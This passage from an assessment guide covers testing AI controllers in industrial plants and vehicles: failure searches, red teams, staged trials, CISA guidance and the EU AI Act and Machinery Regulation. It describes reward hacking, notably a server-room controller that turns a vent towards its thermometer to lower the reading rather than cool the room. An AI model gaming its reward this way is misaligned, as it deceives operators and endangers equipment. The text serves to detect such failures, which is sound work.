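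A failure found in simulation still has to be repeated on hardware, because the search program is an optimiser and can exploit a mistake in the simulator just as a policy can. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the program did not draw its runs at random, and it may have missed the conditions that cause failures. The assessor can test the search by hiding a known fault in a copy of the system. If the search misses that fault, finding no failures in the real system is weak evidence that it has none.

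To look for reward hacking, developers have to vary the policy as well as the conditions. They can train several new policies on the same reward, with larger networks and more training than the product will have. They can then compare each policy's score with the separate measurement of the outcome or, where a learned verifier supplies the reward, with scores from verifiers held out of training. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking could appear suddenly as networks got larger. If one of the extra policies hacks the reward, then the reward contains a loophole that the next version of the product might exploit, though the current version may not.

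### Red teams

A search program covers only the conditions someone has listed. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, may notice an unlocked door or a technician's unattended laptop that nobody listed. CISA recommends regular red-teaming of AI systems in industrial plants.

As with a patch defence, the team testing the system should know how the protections work. The assessor should also read the rules the team worked under. If the managers excluded the maintenance contractor's login and the roof sensors from the test, the results don't show whether either is secure.

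Comparing the findings of two red teams that worked separately gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the first team finds eight weaknesses and the second finds six, four of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the weaknesses on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 12 in total. The teams found ten different ones between them, so about two are still undiscovered.

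These numbers are too small to give a precise estimate, and the estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses. Even so, if the two teams had found eight and six weaknesses with none in common, many more would probably remain.

### Trials in stages

CISA advises operators to begin testing on equipment built for that purpose, where simple tests allow quick changes, and to move to more realistic equipment as the system matures. Later tests can include hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. The system should go into the working plant for further tests only after sufficient testing outside production.

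It is worth adding a stage called shadow running, in which the learned controller reads the live sensors and records its commands while the old controller runs the machine. The server room could go through these stages:

| Stage | Set-up | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy controls a simulated room | Failures in thousands of rare conditions | Anything the simulator leaves out |
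| Hardware in the loop | The real controller and thermometer, with a heated box that follows the simulated temperature | Late commands, noisy readings and software crashes | Air currents in the real room |
| Shadow running | The policy receives live readings but has no control | Strange commands in real conditions | The effects of those commands |
| Limited operation | The policy runs the room on alternate days, with the cut-out connected | Real effects on temperature and power | Rare weather and most attacks |

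The vent example shows why the order of the stages matters and why none can replace the others. A simulator without air currents would never reveal that the controller can lower the reading by turning the vent towards the thermometer. Shadow running would record that command but not carry it out, so the reading would not drop, and someone would have to read the commands and ask why the controller issued that one. In limited operation, a separate sensor inside a server would show the room getting warmer.

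CISA does not define how much testing is enough, so the developers should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before they see any results. One condition might be 30 days without an unexplained trip of the cut-out. If they set the conditions afterwards, they may be tempted to choose ones that the system has already met.

### Guidance for industrial plants

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is for organisations that run critical infrastructure. It has four principles:

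- understand AI, including its particular risks and its effect on the skills of staff;
- consider whether the plant has a good reason to use it, and what will happen to the plant's data;
- set up governance and testing;
- build oversight and failsafe measures into the system.

Under the second principle, operators should first ask whether an established technology would meet their needs. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, summarises this as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). Deciding not to deploy is therefore a valid result of an assessment.

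CISA gives a fictional example in which a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Having several targets is sensible, because a model judged only on maintenance costs could score well by recommending less maintenance. But the only risk mentioned in the example is that the company might replace equipment too early. An assessor should add the risk of a missed failure, which could be much worse.

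The advice becomes stricter as AI controls the machinery more directly. The agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. For other kinds of AI, CISA recommends limiting active control unless a person is involved, since a problem may grow before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, the design should include points where a person steps in, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

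Human intervention works only if there is time for it. In the server room, a complete loss of cooling raises the temperature from 27 °C to 30 °C in less than eight minutes. A technician might respond in time during the day but probably not at night. The pendulum described earlier needed a decision every 2 milliseconds, which only an automatic monitor could provide. People are better suited to approving a new policy or a change to a limit than to intervening when a machine is already failing.

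Operators also need to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance, so that the plant reverts when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. An assessor should ask to see the plant revert, because an untested fallback may not work.

CISA prefers that plants push data out of their network to the AI system, without giving that system lasting access to the plant. This suits a model that recommends maintenance, because a person can read the recommendation and act on it. It can't fully protect a plant with a learned controller, because commands have to travel back to the equipment. In that case, the assessor should ask what checks each command as it enters the control network.

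CISA's table of risks includes model drift and the manipulation of data, models and software, but not reward hacking. The omission is understandable, since the agencies describe the table as incomplete and most of the plant models in their examples only make predictions. But an assessor who used the table as a checklist could miss the reward hacking in the vent example, because nobody has manipulated that controller and the room hasn't changed since training.

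Some of the agencies' other advice would still help, such as training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. A technician who walks into a room at 31 °C will doubt a thermometer that reads 24 °C. However, the guidance is voluntary, and CISA notes that current international standards for AI are designed mainly for office computing, not industrial equipment.

### Where standards and laws put the two failures

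Four standards matter most for vehicles. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the evaluation of autonomous products, including self-driving cars.

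Outside the vehicle industry, ETSI (2026), a European standards body, has announced EN 304 223, a set of basic security requirements for AI. European law adds the Machinery Regulation and Article 15 of the AI Act. The middle column of the table gives the closest fit for reward hacking, though judging the fit is partly interpretation.

| Document | Reward hacking | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
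| ISO 21448 | A shortcoming in a function that works as built | Outside its scope |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Outside its scope | Its main subject |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An unsafe output from an AI component | Mostly a matter for ISO/SAE 21434 |
| UL 4600 | A hazard that the developer's safety argument has to address | Part of the same argument, with less detail |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not among the threats that ETSI highlights | Its main subject |
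| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and inconsistencies (paragraph 4) | Attacks by unauthorised third parties (paragraph 5) |
| Machinery Regulation | General safety of the machine | Protection against malicious corruption |

Dividing the work between safety and security teams can leave some attacks untested. A safety team that follows ISO 21448 may exclude the stop-sign stickers because they are deliberate, while a security team may treat them as a weakness in the vision model and leave them to the safety team. A vehicle assessor should ask which team tested for the sticker attack.

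ETSI's baseline standard has 13 principles and covers an AI system from design to the end of its life. It addresses threats including data poisoning, model manipulation and adversarial attacks. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists the standard as valid from 31 December 2025 and lists no directive or regulation alongside it. Meeting the standard is therefore useful evidence of a supplier's good security practice, but does not by itself show that its product complies with EU law.

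#### Article 15 of the AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, whose official text is on the European Commission's website, applies to high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through poisoning and adversarial examples. Reward hacking involves no third party, so it belongs under paragraph 4.

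Paragraph 4 also has a rule about feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can make a model's inputs differ from its training data without any attack. The vent creates a similar loop, because the controller's command changes the next thermometer reading. But the rule applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. The server-room policy has stopped learning, so the more general wording about errors and faults would have to cover it.

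Paragraph 5 may also have a gap, because the technician who puts a cold drink beside the thermometer is allowed to be in the room and so may not count as an unauthorised third party. A court might read the paragraph more broadly, but an assessor should test this case whatever the law requires.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. Suppliers have to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and the assessor should ask how they chose the test runs behind those figures.

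The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the dates from which Article 15 of the AI Act applies, but not the article's wording. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

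Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore lawfully sell a machine in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15, so a buyer should ask when the first unit went on sale. It is less clear whether retraining a policy counts as a significant design change, so a supplier that plans to retrain needs legal advice.

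The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only to improve performance or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a controller an energy-saving tool if its failure could hurt people.

A high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The supplier still has to show accuracy and robustness separately, and reward hacking would fall under those requirements.

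#### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by Germany's occupational safety institute, BAuA.

The consultancy Conformance explains that connected machines will need protection against accidental or malicious corruption and will have to record changes to their software. These measures should help against an intruder who replaces a policy file, but they are less likely to help with the vent, because the controller's software has not changed.

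A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". An assessor should ask whether the supplier thinks this category includes a component that stopped learning before it went on sale, because the answer may determine whether anyone independent has examined the component.

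The July 2026 amendment also changed how AI law applies to machinery. Previously, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would have applied directly to such machines, according to an explanatory document on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. The European Commission now has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through further legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements should reflect Article 15 and the duty to report serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, points out that the practical effect depends on their content.

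New industrial robots may therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation for about a year and a half before its AI requirements apply. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. A buyer who wants that protection sooner can require it in the contract.

### One case or two

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A security case does the same for resistance to attack. Companies have good reasons to keep the two separate. Operators and accident investigators need to read the safety case, but the security case describes weaknesses that would help an attacker. The two also become outdated at different speeds, because a part such as a cooling pump wears fairly steadily, while a newly published attack can suddenly undermine a security case.

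The main argument for a joint safety and security case is that each half depends on assumptions that the other half can disprove. Suppose the server room has two cut-outs, and each fails in 1 emergency in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail in only 1 emergency in a million. But if their sensors are on the same open shelf, a visitor with two cold packs can disable both. The safety engineers' figure doesn't account for this attack, although it is correct for worn parts. A separate security case could also miss the problem, because the visitor never touches a computer.

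Software updates create another conflict. A patch may close a security hole in the learned controller's computer, but it also changes the system that passed the 3,000 runs, so engineers must either leave the hole open while they retest or run untested software. If they have shown that a small, separate limiter keeps the room safe whatever the controller does, they can patch the controller quickly without changing the limiter. The safety and security teams have to agree on that design before the first urgent patch arrives.

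A fully joint safety and security case is longer, few people can judge all of it, and strong evidence in one half can distract from a gap in the other. It is probably most practical to write separate safety and security cases that share a list of hazards and assumptions. Each assumption, such as "no visitor can reach the cut-out's sensor", should have a named owner, and any change to it should prompt a review of both cases. Reward hacking would go in the safety case, but the evidence should come from a determined search for loopholes as well as a count of runs without incident.

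### Questions for the assessor

Any answer in the right-hand column is a reason to withhold approval until the developers have fixed the problem.

| Question | Disqualifying answer |
|---|---|
| What shows that the machine does its job, apart from its reward? | "The reward is high." |
| How did you choose the test runs? | "We repeated our usual demonstration." |
| How many versions took the final test? | "We only kept the one that passed." |
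| Can your failure search find a fault that we hide? | "We have never tried that." |
| What did the red team know, and what was off limits? | "We kept the defences secret from them." |
| What is the worst command the controller could give, and what would stop it? | "It has never given a dangerous command." |
| Could one person or one fault mislead both the controller and its limiter? | "They use the same sensor." |
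| Who supplied the data, reward, simulator and model, and who can change them? | "The supplier takes care of that." |
| When did staff last run the machine without the learned component? | "We would need the supplier's help." |
| What do you test again after an update or retraining? | "Nothing, because the old version passed." |
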